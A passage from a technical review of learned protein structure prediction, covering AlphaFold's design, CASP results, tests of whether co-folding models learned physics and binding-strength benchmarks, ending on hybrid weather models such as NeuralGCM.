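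AlphaFold 2 then feeds its result back in as an extra input and runs the network again, usually three times. DeepMind calls this *recycling*. The Oxford blog post describes from memory graphs from the CASP conference in which the first pass often scored 70–80 on CASP's 100-point scale and later passes rose above 90.

DeepMind trained the network on the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, together with AlphaFold's own confident predictions for sequences of unknown structure. The main training loss is the *frame-aligned point error*, which compares the predicted and true structures as seen from each residue in turn:

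$$L = \frac{1}{10}\;\underset{i,\,j}{\text{mean}}\;\min\Big(10,\;\big\lVert \hat{T}_i^{-1}\hat{x}_j - T_i^{-1}x_j \big\rVert\Big)$$

$T_i$ is the position and orientation of residue $i$, $x_j$ is the position of atom $j$, and the hats mark predictions. $T_i^{-1}x_j$ is the position of atom $j$ in coordinates fixed to residue $i$. Distances are in ångströms, and in most training examples errors above 10 Å count as 10 Å.

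Suppose a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, and the network predicts each half exactly but gets the hinge so wrong that, measured from any residue, every atom in the opposite half is more than 10 Å out of place. Half of the atoms then have no error and the other half reach the 10 Å cap, so the loss is 0.5. Aligning the two structures as a whole would instead spread the error across both halves. The loss also penalises mirror images, which a loss based only on distances would miss because a mirror image preserves every distance.

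For each residue, the network also outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how many of the distances to nearby atoms are about right. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that DeepMind made five predictions per target and ranked them by pLDDT. This ranking captured 86% of the improvement that a perfect choice among the five would have brought. A low score can also mean that a stretch of the protein has no fixed shape.

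### What the designers built in

AlphaFold 2 contains a good deal of geometry and chemistry that people put there on purpose.

| Knowledge | How it enters AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles within a residue hardly vary | The structure module places atoms using standard values |
| Moving or turning a whole protein doesn't change its shape | The structure module uses only relative positions |
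| The distances among three residues limit one another | The triangle updates combine all three pairs |
| The amino acids in proteins are left-handed | The main loss penalises mirror images |
| The chain stays joined and atoms don't overlap | DeepMind added a penalty late in training |

The network is not a theory of folding, because it has no formula for energy, water or temperature and its rounds don't represent moments in time. A force field is used only at the end, when a program called Amber makes small adjustments to remove bad bonds and overlapping atoms. Jumper and colleagues report that these adjustments hardly change the structure in most cases.

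AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, has less built-in knowledge than AlphaFold 2. It is a *co-folding model*, which predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it, such as DNA or a drug. Rigid triangles and side-chain twist angles suit amino acids but not arbitrary drug molecules, so DeepMind replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the type of network that GenCast uses. The diffusion model starts from random positions for all the atoms and uses the pair representation to guide how it removes the noise.

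The diffusion model works with plain coordinates. DeepMind trained the network on randomly rotated copies of each structure instead of building in the rule that rotating a protein doesn't change its structure, as it had before. The network learned such rules well but not perfectly. In DeepMind's test on proteins with bound drug-like molecules, 4.4% of the predictions had an atom group with the wrong handedness, and AlphaFold 3 sometimes places atoms on top of one another. It can also predict an ordered structure for a stretch that has none. DeepMind reduced this problem by adding predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data.

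The redesign made little difference for single protein chains. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* compares the two versions on 12 single-chain targets from the 2024 round of CASP. AlphaFold 2 averaged 82.5 points, and two set-ups of AlphaFold 3 averaged 83.0 and 83.8.

### How CASP scores a structure

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted backbone over the experimental one and finds the percentage of residues whose central carbon atoms are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their correct positions. The score is the average of the four percentages:

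$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Suppose the errors for a ten-residue protein are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.3, 1.7, 2.5, 3.6, 6 and 12 Å. Four residues are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å, so GDT_TS is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90)/4 = 67.5. The root mean square error is 4.5 Å. If the last residue were a loose tail 30 Å out of place, the root mean square error would more than double to 9.8 Å, but GDT_TS would stay at 67.5. GDT_TS is therefore a better measure for rough models, where a few badly placed residues can make the root mean square error large even if the fold is mostly right.

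According to the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), a score above 50 usually means the overall fold is correct. A score of 80 corresponds to a root mean square error of about 2.5 Å, and 90 to about 1.5 Å. Before 2020 the organisers expected scores to level off at about 90, because experimental structures contain errors too.

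### UNRES and AlphaFold 2 on the same test

The 2020 round, CASP14, was the fourteenth. Research teams had up to three weeks to return their predictions. Assessors divided the larger proteins into *domains*, compact parts they could score separately.

Three versions of UNRES were entered, each using different amounts of outside information. The basic version used only weak hints from the program PSIPRED about which stretches form helices and strands. The second also used a list of residues predicted to touch, taken mostly from structures submitted by other groups' automatic servers. The third used fragments on which the best of those server models agreed. Antoniak and colleagues report the average score of each version's top-ranked structures, and Jumper and colleagues report the matching average for AlphaFold 2.

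| Entry | Average GDT_TS | Average z-score, 92 domains | Score left when the chain is four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNRES | 29.2 | −1.26 | 50% |
| UNRES with predicted contacts | 39.3 | −0.75 | 50% |
| UNRES with templates | 56.4 | 0.44 | 76% |
| AlphaFold 2 | 88.0 | 2.65 | 86% |

The z-scores come from CASP's *TS Analysis*, which ranks 146 groups. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which an entry beat the average group on a target, with very poor predictions counted as −2. AlphaFold 2 ranked first and the basic form of UNRES about 120th.

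DeepMind's better-known figure for AlphaFold 2 is a median of 92.4, but the mean is the right figure to compare with UNRES's averages. It is lower because a few poor predictions pull it down. The averages don't cover quite the same targets. AlphaFold 2's is for 92 domains, while those for UNRES seem to also include 19 whole multi-domain proteins, which are harder to predict. Even if the basic form of UNRES had scored zero on all 19, its average on the separate domains would be only about 35, so the gap on matching targets is at least about 50 points.

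UNRES's 29.2 isn't a score for physics alone, either, because PSIPRED is a learned program and most of the simulations started from other groups' server models. The basic form of UNRES started mostly from reasonable folds and finished, on average, with poor ones. The template form drew on the same pool of server models and stayed within about two points of the pool's average in every class of difficulty, so the pool must have averaged somewhere in the mid-50s.

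The energy function probably caused that result by ranking wrong shapes above the right one. Poor search can't easily explain it, because the program started from a good structure. The hottest copies of the chain would soon have lost their starting shape, but an accurate energy function should have kept the colder copies near it.

A better physics code might have outperformed UNRES, whose developers see its coarse model of the protein chain as its main weakness against data-based methods. They had also spent the two years before CASP14 preparing the program for very large complexes and did not change its energy function. But simulating every atom would have been far too slow for most of these targets. Even UNRES needed up to a day on 576 processor cores for a protein of 200 residues, and about six days for one of 500.

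Antoniak and colleagues also fitted a curve to each entry's scores against the number of residues $N$:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} \approx b\,N^{-a}$$

The exponent $a$ was about 0.5 for UNRES with or without contacts, 0.20 with templates and 0.11 for AlphaFold 2, though the points scatter widely around the curves. If small errors accumulated uncorrected along the chain, like the steps of a random walk, one would expect an exponent of 0.5. AlphaFold 2's accuracy declines much more slowly with chain length, and part of that decline may arise because experimental structures of large proteins also tend to be less accurate.

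Physics improved some predictions once templates had supplied a rough fold. On domains with no recognisable relative of known structure, the template-based version of UNRES scored about one point higher than the server models it drew on, and on multi-domain proteins about two points higher. On easier domains it scored one to two points lower. These differences are small and statistically weak.

### The other groups in 2020

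AlphaFold 2 was also far ahead of groups that combined learned predictions with older search programs. David Baker's group, which came second, used a network to predict constraints on the structure and Rosetta to find a shape that satisfied them. *Protein Structure Prediction* compares the leading groups by TM-score, another measure of overall similarity, from 0 to 1. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 over 87 targets and Baker's group averaged 0.74. On the 23 targets with no recognisable relative of known structure, the averages were 0.84 and 0.61.

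Kryshtafovych and colleagues also concluded from the results that CASP's organisers had apparently been wrong to assume that data could lead only to an approximate structure and that physics would be essential for placing atoms precisely. The organisers had held this assumption since 2008, when they introduced a separate test of *refinement*, in which groups received a rough model and tried to improve it, often with molecular dynamics. In 2020 only four refinement methods improved, on average, the models they were given, and none produced anything as accurate as AlphaFold 2's direct predictions.

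### Where AlphaFold 2 struggled

One CASP14 target shows how much AlphaFold 2 relied on its alignments. The target was an RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues, which CASP also released in pieces. Database searches with some of the pieces alone found few related sequences, and AlphaFold 2 scored 16.6 on the piece called T1043. DeepMind then searched with the whole sequence, kept only the alignment columns for that piece, and ran the network again on the same residues. The score rose to 76.2. For another piece, T1033, it rose from 44.0 to 89.0. Jumper and colleagues estimated that a good prediction needs about 30 sufficiently different sequences.

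DeepMind staff intervened on three targets, including this one, and their changes raised AlphaFold 2's average by a total of 1.14 points. By the end of the round, an improved automatic version did about as well without their help.

AlphaFold 2 also did badly on one part of a bacterial flagellum, with a best score of 50.5. CASP had asked for a single copy of the protein, but in the real structure neighbouring copies interlock and affect one another's shape. Another apparent failure, on T1029, was largely due to errors in the laboratory's structure. When researchers reanalysed the experimental data, the corrected structure agreed with AlphaFold 2's prediction at a score of 89. For a transport protein that switches between two shapes, AlphaFold 2's first five predictions all showed the same one. DeepMind obtained the other by cutting the alignment down to 30 sequences and supplying templates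 in that shape.

CASP's organizers now considered the problem of predicting a single protein's structure from its sequence essentially solved, at least for proteins with enough relatives. The programs still didn't show how a protein folds, which researchers had at least tried to work out with molecular dynamics.

### From CASP15 to CASP17

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but AlphaFold 2 still dominated it. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found that no group stood out, because most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Many gained their edge by finding more related sequences or trying several alignments. AlphaFold 2 averaged 73 points when run automatically with default settings, according to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*. The drop from 88 doesn't mean the program became worse, because the targets change from round to round.

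ESMFold, which doesn't use an alignment, came second in that comparison for backbone accuracy, with 61.6 points. It builds on a *protein language model*, a network trained on a huge number of protein sequences to predict missing amino acids. To do this well, the network has to learn which residues tend to change together. Its parameters then hold some of the information in an alignment, so the program doesn't have to look it up for each new protein.

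In the 2024 round, CASP16, at least some predictions had the right fold for every domain, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, call the prediction of single proteins and domains largely solved. Complexes of several proteins were harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the complexes as highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to their targets, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. Most groups again relied on a version of AlphaFold.

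Antibodies are difficult to predict partly because the body produces a new one within weeks, so the antibody and its target have no long history of coevolution that would show up in a sequence alignment.

In May 2026, the biomedical institute Biohub released ESMFold2. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that ESMFold2 beat AlphaFold 3 in Biohub's tests at predicting complexes, including antibodies with their targets. Like the first ESMFold, it builds on a protein language model, in this case one trained on billions of proteins. Biohub has used ESMFold2 to predict 1.1 billion structures. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist at Seoul National University, wants to know how well it handles proteins very different from known ones, which were a weakness of the first ESMFold. Biohub didn't compare it directly with some other strong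 open-source models.

For CASP17, whose results came out in November 2026, the organisers chose targets to expose the remaining weaknesses. CASP (2026) describes the previous round as suggesting a plateau and lists what is still hard:

- antibodies and other immune proteins bound to their targets;
- drug-like molecules bound to proteins, especially where no similar complex is known;
- RNA and DNA, for which learned models had usually done no better than older methods;
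- proteins that take several shapes;
- proteins with few known relatives, such as many from viruses, and very large complexes.

A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and for immune complexes. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the team's system, EnsembleFold, which gathers additional evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs in parallel, and picks the highest-scoring candidate. Nankai University's *MIEnsembles-Server*, apparently the same team's public entry, similarly combines deep learning with repeated sampling of the alignment. Six years after AlphaFold 2, the leading system still depends on coevolution and learned networks rather than physics codes.

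### Programs written by AI agents

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI agents could predict structures with their own programs. It gave 12 coding agents targets from CASP16 and a time limit, and barred them from using other neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 points when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't.

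These figures are close to the 56.4 and 29.2 that UNRES scored with and without templates, although the targets were different. With databases, the agents scored almost as well as AlphaFold 3 on proteins that resembled known structures. When a search found no template, their average was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. Even the lower figure may partly reflect memorization, because a language model can learn known proteins during training. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that such models predict structures from memory.

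The agents could also use Rosetta and a traditional force field to judge which of two attempts was better, but these judgements were barely more reliable than chance. AlphaFold 2 is much better at this task. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports that, even without an alignment, it outperformed every method entered in CASP14's test of ranking finished models. This raises the possibility that AlphaFold 2 has learned something like an energy function.

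## Whether learned structure models have learned physics

"State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold" (2022) tested how well AlphaFold 2 ranks finished structures and proposed that the network had learned an approximate energy function. Under this hypothesis, the sequence alignment solves the search problem by bringing the network close to the right shape, and the network then moves downhill on an energy surface it learned in training. If so, AlphaFold 2 learned from data the kind of knowledge that chemists write into force fields.

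### Ranking structures without an alignment

To make AlphaFold 2 judge a candidate structure, or *decoy*, the researchers supplied the decoy as a template. They gave the network the protein's sequence but no alignment. They also blanked out the template's amino acids and removed most of its side-chain atoms, because the network became overconfident when the template's sequence matched the protein's. Each decoy's score was

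$$\text{score} = \text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(\text{decoy}, \text{output})$$

The first two factors are AlphaFold 2's confidence in the local detail and in the overall fold of its output. The last is the TM-score between that output and the decoy. It is needed because the network may alter the decoy, in which case its confidence refers to the altered version.

The researchers tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of decoys made by Rosetta. The rank correlation between a decoy's score and its true quality averaged 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Rosetta's energy function reached 0.760, and DeepAccNet, a network trained specifically to estimate structural accuracy, reached 0.831.

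AlphaFold 2 probably wasn't just recalling the right structures and comparing the decoys with them. Without an alignment or a template, it predicted these proteins with an average TM-score of only 0.408, which usually means the wrong fold. In another experiment, one copy of the network proposed shapes and a second copy judged them. This search clearly improved on AlphaFold 2's predictions from the sequence alone for 50 of 123 proteins, as one would expect if the network could recognise a good shape but not find one.

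These results are good evidence that AlphaFold 2 can judge protein shapes, but it could be using statistics about what folded proteins look like, as several of Rosetta's energy terms do. A physical energy function should also work in less ordinary situations, such as when a protein has two stable shapes or when someone changes the atoms that hold a molecule in place.

### Folding routes and proteins with two folds

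Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane published a more sceptical test in 2022. They compared the intermediate shapes that structure prediction programs produce on the way to an answer with laboratory data on how real proteins fold. These shapes carried some information about whether a protein folds in one step or through stable intermediates, but a trivial classifier using features such as chain length predicted this better. The shapes also didn't match measured folding rates.

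This shows that AlphaFold 2's successive refinements don't simulate folding. It is weaker evidence that AlphaFold 2 hasn't learned an energy function, because a program can have the right energies and still reach the lowest-energy structure by a physically impossible route. Rosetta, which has an explicit energy function, was among the programs that did badly.

Proteins that switch between two folds test the hypothesis more directly, since an accurate energy function should give both folds a low energy. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues reported generating more than 280,000 structures for such proteins with versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. AlphaFold succeeded for 35% of the proteins whose two folds were probably in the training data, and for one of seven outside it. Selecting structures by AlphaFold 2's confidence scores also tended to discard those that matched the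 alternative fold. The group concluded that some of the successes came from memorised structures.

### Binding sites that should no longer bind

Co-folding models place small molecules, or *ligands*, on proteins very accurately in standard tests. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of their true positions, while the best earlier result was 38%. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) examines whether such models respond correctly when someone removes the physical reasons for binding.

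Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds the cell's fuel molecule, ATP. Positively charged residues in the binding site hold ATP's negatively charged phosphates. Masters and colleagues changed all 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP, in three ways:

- **Removal.** Every residue became glycine, which has almost no side chain.
- **Packing.** Every residue became phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily ring fills the site.
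- **Inversion.** Each residue became one with very different size and polarity, so that a small polar residue might become a large oily one.

They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran *funnel metadynamics*, a form of molecular dynamics that pushes a ligand in and out of its binding site to estimate how often the ligand would be bound.

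| CDK2 binding site | Time ATP is bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four co-folding models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All place ATP in the site |
| Removal | 42% | All keep ATP in much the same position |
| Packing | 0% | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 keep ATP entirely in the site; the other two shift it but still favour the site |
| Inversion | 0% | All keep ATP in the site, some with overlapping atoms |

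The packing and inversion results are clear failures, but the removal result is not, because the simulation suggests ATP would still bind fairly often through its contacts with the backbone.

The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex it did not include, MEK1 with an inhibitor. RoseTTAFold All-Atom couldn't place the inhibitor correctly even in the unaltered protein. The other three models could, and they kept it in nearly the same position after every change. The researchers then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes with the same alterations. Its more confident predictions put the ligand within 2 Å of the original position in 78% of unaltered complexes and still did so in 42–52% of altered ones.

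The models responded somewhat better to changes in the ligand. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's phosphates with groups carrying up to three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved the molecule partly out of the site, while the other two models' predictions barely changed. In a different enzyme, they blocked glucose's hydrogen bonds by adding methyl groups one at a time. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the site after the first methyl group, although in the simulation it still stayed bound 81% of the time. That share fell to 6% after two groups and to zero after three, but Boltz-1 kept even the fully modified sugar close to the site.

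### What the referees objected to

The journal's *Peer Review File* contains several objections to these tests. One referee found the failures unsurprising because developers designed the models to predict structures for pairs already known to bind. This is a fair point about how to use the models, but a co-folding model can place a ligand anywhere on the protein, so it could have moved ATP out of a site full of phenylalanine.

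Another referee argued that the altered structures had confidence scores below 90, so users would know not to trust them. Masters and colleagues replied that AlphaFold 3 got about 80% of the 285 unaltered complexes right, but fewer than 5% of the 285 had an average ligand confidence above 90. A user who accepted only scores above 90 would discard nearly all the correct predictions too. Outeiral, also a referee, thought two case studies were too few, which led to the test on 285 complexes.

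The referee who raised the confidence scores also noted that changing a few residues hardly affects an alignment, so a model that relies on alignments would be expected to miss the change. Masters and colleagues answered that proteins and small molecules have no shared evolutionary record to guide the ligand's placement, and that Chai-1 failed without using an alignment. The Chai-1 result doesn't fully settle the matter, because the model uses a protein language model, which can partly stand in for an alignment. Masters and colleagues also conceded that no laboratory experiment had confirmed that the altered proteins fail to bind. Their evidence comes from simulations of only a few of the systems.

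Physics methods that need less computation did no better, and only the computationally intensive simulations gave the expected answer. In a rough energy calculation by Masters and colleagues, ATP bound more strongly to the phenylalanine-filled site than to the normal one (−236 against −194 kJ/mol). A docking program, which fits a ligand into a given protein structure, put ATP back within 2.3 Å of its original position in the filled site. The docking used structures that AlphaFold 3 had predicted with ATP present, though, so they may have had room left for it.

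### Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 as energy functions

Failures like these could come from the training data or from the design of the network. *Boltz-1 as a force field*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines the design by treating Boltz-1 as a *machine-learned interatomic potential*, a network trained to predict the energy of a set of atoms from their positions. The paper finds that Boltz-1 learns energies poorly and traces the problem to how it represents distances between atoms when its attention mechanism calculates how strongly they should influence each other. Modifying this representation and making other small changes made Boltz-1 significantly better at learning energies.

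Distances matter so much because van der Waals energies change steeply with them. A network can place most atoms within 1 Å of their correct positions without needing to learn such a steep function. The result concerns what the architecture can learn, so it doesn't rule out that the trained Boltz-1 has learned some cruder measure of energy.

Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, studied the trained Boltz-2 model. A diffusion model gives every shape some probability of appearing, which one can convert into an energy:

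$$F(s) = -\ln p(s)$$

Here $s$ describes the protein's shape, for example by the distance between two of its parts, and $p(s)$ is how often the model generates that shape. If Boltz-2 had learned physics completely, $F$ would match the protein's real free energy in units of $kT$. A shape with a free energy $5kT$ above that of the most common one would then appear about 1/150 as often.

Rare shapes are hard to measure by running the model repeatedly. Hasyim instead took the random noise that had produced one structure, changed part of it, ran the model from the altered noise, and accepted or rejected the result by a rule like the one Rosetta uses for its moves. Hasyim also penalized shapes that had already come up often, and later corrected the probabilities for the penalty.

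Boltz-2 generated physically reasonable movements, including the opening of the bacterial protein EF-Tu, and the shifts between the protein's parts followed those seen in crystal structures. But the model too strongly favoured crystal-like shapes close to its training data. Hasyim concludes that it has both learned some physics and memorised structures.

### New molecules and familiar pockets

Altered binding sites are deliberately unnatural, so a more practical test is whether the models can handle real molecules they haven't seen. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, had unpublished X-ray structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Of these, 489 were clear enough to score predictions against.

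AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed roughly 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true positions, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. The docking program DOCK3.7, which scores positions with simplified physical energies, placed 40%. It started from an experimental structure of Mac1 bound to another inhibitor, while the learned models received only the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. A referee of the preprint, *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, objected that DOCK3.7 had used only one of dozens of available Mac1 structures, and that docking results depend heavily on this choice. The researchers replied that the structure was a reasonable choice, though perhaps not the best one.

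AlphaFold 3 often placed the ligand correctly in a protein whose shape it had predicted wrongly. In 20 of the structures, a loop of Mac1 had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. It also found only four of the 19 cases in which the backbone had twisted, and predicted eight twists that hadn't happened. In a physical calculation, the ligand's position depends on the shape of the protein around it, so Kim and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that the model has learned typical interaction patterns instead of a deeper physical picture.

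Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested how much such success depends on similarity to the training data. They collected 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and a similar model, Protenix. They matched each one to the most similar complex in the training data, judging similarity by how much of the binding pocket the two shared and how closely the ligands overlapped in it. All four models were less accurate on complexes that were less similar to their closest training example.

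The unfamiliar complexes weren't physically harder. When Škrinjar and colleagues docked each ligand back into its own experimental protein structure, success was about the same at every level of similarity. This test is idealised, because nobody has that structure until the complex is solved. Docking into proteins predicted by AlphaFold 3 was again less successful on unfamiliar complexes.

For familiar complexes, a much simpler method came close to AlphaFold 3 by copying the ligand's position from the nearest training example and making small adjustments. Škrinjar and colleagues also found that 87% of the benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 had scored well closely resembled its training data. Boltz-2 was trained on nearly two more years of structures, so more cases were familiar to it, but it was not clearly better on unfamiliar ones. Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*,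 reports the same weakness in two later models, PEARL and OpenFold3. Walters also found that Boltz-2 put most ligands that bind at a secondary site into the protein's main site, typically 10–20 Å away.

In the Mac1 study, by contrast, AlphaFold 3's errors had no meaningful relation to a ligand's chemical similarity to known ones. The difference is probably because chemically different molecules can occupy a pocket in the same way, and as many as 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 molecules were public before the training cutoffs. The study is therefore better evidence that co-folding works for new molecules in a well-studied pocket than that it works for new pockets.

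Drug discovery also requires telling molecules that bind from those that don't. Kim and colleagues assessed this on 2,340 molecules that earlier docking searches had picked out for three other proteins and laboratories had then tested. The table gives the percent chance that a method scores a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder, where guessing would give 50.

| Protein | DOCK3.7 | Boltz-2 binding strength | AlphaFold 3 confidence |
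|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 79 | 84 | 56 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 77 | 68 | 61 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 71 | 71 | 46 |

DOCK3.7 had an advantage because docking had selected the molecules. But it is about 10,000 times faster than the co-folding models, and the learned models showed no general advantage over it here.

### Predicting how tightly a molecule binds

Docking uses a crude version of physics. The standard physics method for comparing similar drug candidates is *free energy perturbation* (FEP). Simulating a drug as it binds and leaves would usually take too long, so FEP gradually turns molecule A into a similar molecule B inside the computer, once in the protein and once in water. It does this through a series of artificial in-between molecules, using molecular dynamics to sample each one. The free energy difference between two neighbours in the series is

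$$\Delta G = -kT \ln \big\langle e^{-\Delta E/kT} \big\rangle$$

where $\Delta E$ is how much the energy changes if the program switches from one to the next without moving the atoms, and the brackets mean an average over the simulation. Adding up the steps gives the total for each environment, and the difference between the totals shows which molecule binds more tightly:

$$\Delta\Delta G = \Delta G_{A\to B}^{\text{protein}} - \Delta G_{A\to B}^{\text{water}}$$

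If turning A into B takes 3.0 kcal/mol in water but 1.6 in the protein, $\Delta\Delta G$ is −1.4 kcal/mol, and B binds about ten times as tightly as A.

Boltz-2, which a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025, predicts binding strength as well as structure. Its developers reported that it rivalled FEP. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews several later tests, which were less favourable. On ten diverse proteins, Boltz-2 was barely better than commercial docking programs. On *molecular glues*, small molecules that hold two proteins together, it did worse than FEP, and for four of six targets its predictions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the measurements. In another test, it was insensitive to changes in the binding site, much as Masters and colleagues had found for its predecessor.

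*BoltzOmics* found a more favourable result when it compared methods on four proteins that matter for drug safety or cancer treatment. For the normal proteins, Boltz-2's correlation with experiment was about 0.75, against 0.45–0.50 for the three docking programs. For mutated ones, it was 0.48–0.60, against 0.36–0.40. Boltz-2 did better than docking on both, but its correlation fell more on the mutants.

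Newer proprietary models now match FEP on public benchmarks. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced its system IsoDDE in February 2026, and Genesis Molecular AI's *RUBY* (2026) followed in November. RUBY predicts binding strength from the internal pair representation of PEARL, Genesis's co-folding model, without computing the atoms' positions. Genesis compared methods on 58 series of related molecules from the OpenFE benchmark. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured binding strength within a series.

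| Method | Kind | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RUBY | Learned | 0.74 |
| IsoDDE | Learned | 0.73 |
| FEP+, a commercial program | Physics (FEP) | 0.72 |
| OpenFE, an open-source program | Physics (FEP) | 0.65 |
| Boltz-2, as rerun by Genesis | Learned | 0.56 |

Boltz-2 had scored 0.62 on the same benchmark in its developers' own test, which would still put it last. The best learned models now match or slightly beat the best FEP program, though the gap is only 0.02 and both companies tested their own models. The learned models also need far less computing. RUBY takes about four seconds per molecule at its most thorough setting. In the test on molecular glues, FEP cost $28–128 per molecule and Boltz-2 cost $0.06.

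A high correlation on these benchmarks doesn't require much physics. *STORM* (2026) describes a model that uses no three-dimensional structure but performed about as well as Boltz-2 on OpenFE and two other benchmarks. Chemists have measured the binding strengths of millions of molecules, and a network can learn from them which chemical changes tend to strengthen binding. RUBY was trained on 5.4 million such measurements from public sources and on private data.

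Molecules unlike any in the training data are therefore the more informative test. Boltz-2's correlation fell to 0.45 on five active drug programs run by Genesis Molecular AI and the pharmaceutical company Incyte, where RUBY reached 0.59. Genesis did not run FEP on those programs, so the results don't show whether RUBY would keep its narrow lead over FEP. IsoDDE may also do well on unfamiliar molecules. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi told Scientific American that its predictions for molecules vastly different from its training data were especially impressive, but those results come from Isomorphic's own report.

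## Programs that keep some physics code and learn the rest

Many programs combine physics code with learned parts. The smallest learned addition is EMOS, whose four fitted numbers lowered the CRPS of three-day ENS temperature forecasts by 14%. Larger hybrids use a neural network for part of the forecast or simulation itself, and the choice of part determines how accurate the program is and how much of it a person can still read.

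### NeuralGCM and training through the solver

NeuralGCM, from Google Research, keeps the equations for large-scale motion and learns the parametrisations. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, call the code for the equations the *dynamical core*. It steps wind, temperature, surface pressure and water forward using much the same laws as the IFS. A network supplies the $P$ terms, which represent clouds, radiation, rain and turbulence. In simplified form, one step is

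$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \Delta t\,\big[F(x_t) + N_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the atmosphere, $F$ is the readable part and $N_\theta$ is the network with its parameters $\theta$. Like ECMWF's parametrisations, the network works on one column of air at a time. It uses the same parameters for every column on Earth.

Earlier hybrids trained the network separately and then inserted it into a physics code. The network's small errors altered the simulated weather, which gave it inputs unlike those it had trained on, and the combined program could drift or crash. Google instead wrote the dynamical core so that a computer can differentiate it, that is, calculate how much the final forecast would change if any parameter changed slightly. Training runs the whole program for many steps, compares the result with ERA5 and traces the error back through every step to the network.

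In the cooling cup example, if a fraction $a$ of the temperature difference remains after each five-minute step, the temperature after two steps is $23 + 77a^2$. With $a$ at 0.8, that gives 72.3 °C, which is 2.3 °C above the measured temperature. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $2 \times 77 \times 0.8$, or about 123, so lowering $a$ by 2.3/123, or about 0.019, removes nearly all of the error. NeuralGCM's training adjusts all the network's parameters at once in the same way, using derivatives computed through hundreds of steps. Google began with six-hour forecasts and gradually lengthened them to as much as five days, because longer forecasts were inaccurate and unstable early in training. The ensemble version adds random inputs and trains on the CRPS.

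### NeuralGCM against ENS and GenCast

NeuralGCM's ensemble runs on a grid of about 140 km, eight times coarser than the one ENS used in 2020. Kochkov and colleagues averaged both models' forecasts for that year onto a 1.5° grid and found that NeuralGCM still had a lower CRPS than ENS for almost every variable, height and lead time.

*U-Cast* (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026) lists scores from the same test beside those of GenCast and the paper's own learned model, also called U-Cast. The table compares each ensemble's CRPS for the height of the 500 hPa surface with that of ENS.

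| Ensemble | Kind | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | 2% higher | 6% lower | 3% lower |
| GenCast | Learned | 10% lower | 7% lower | 3% lower |
| U-Cast | Learned | 12% lower | 8% lower | 3% lower |

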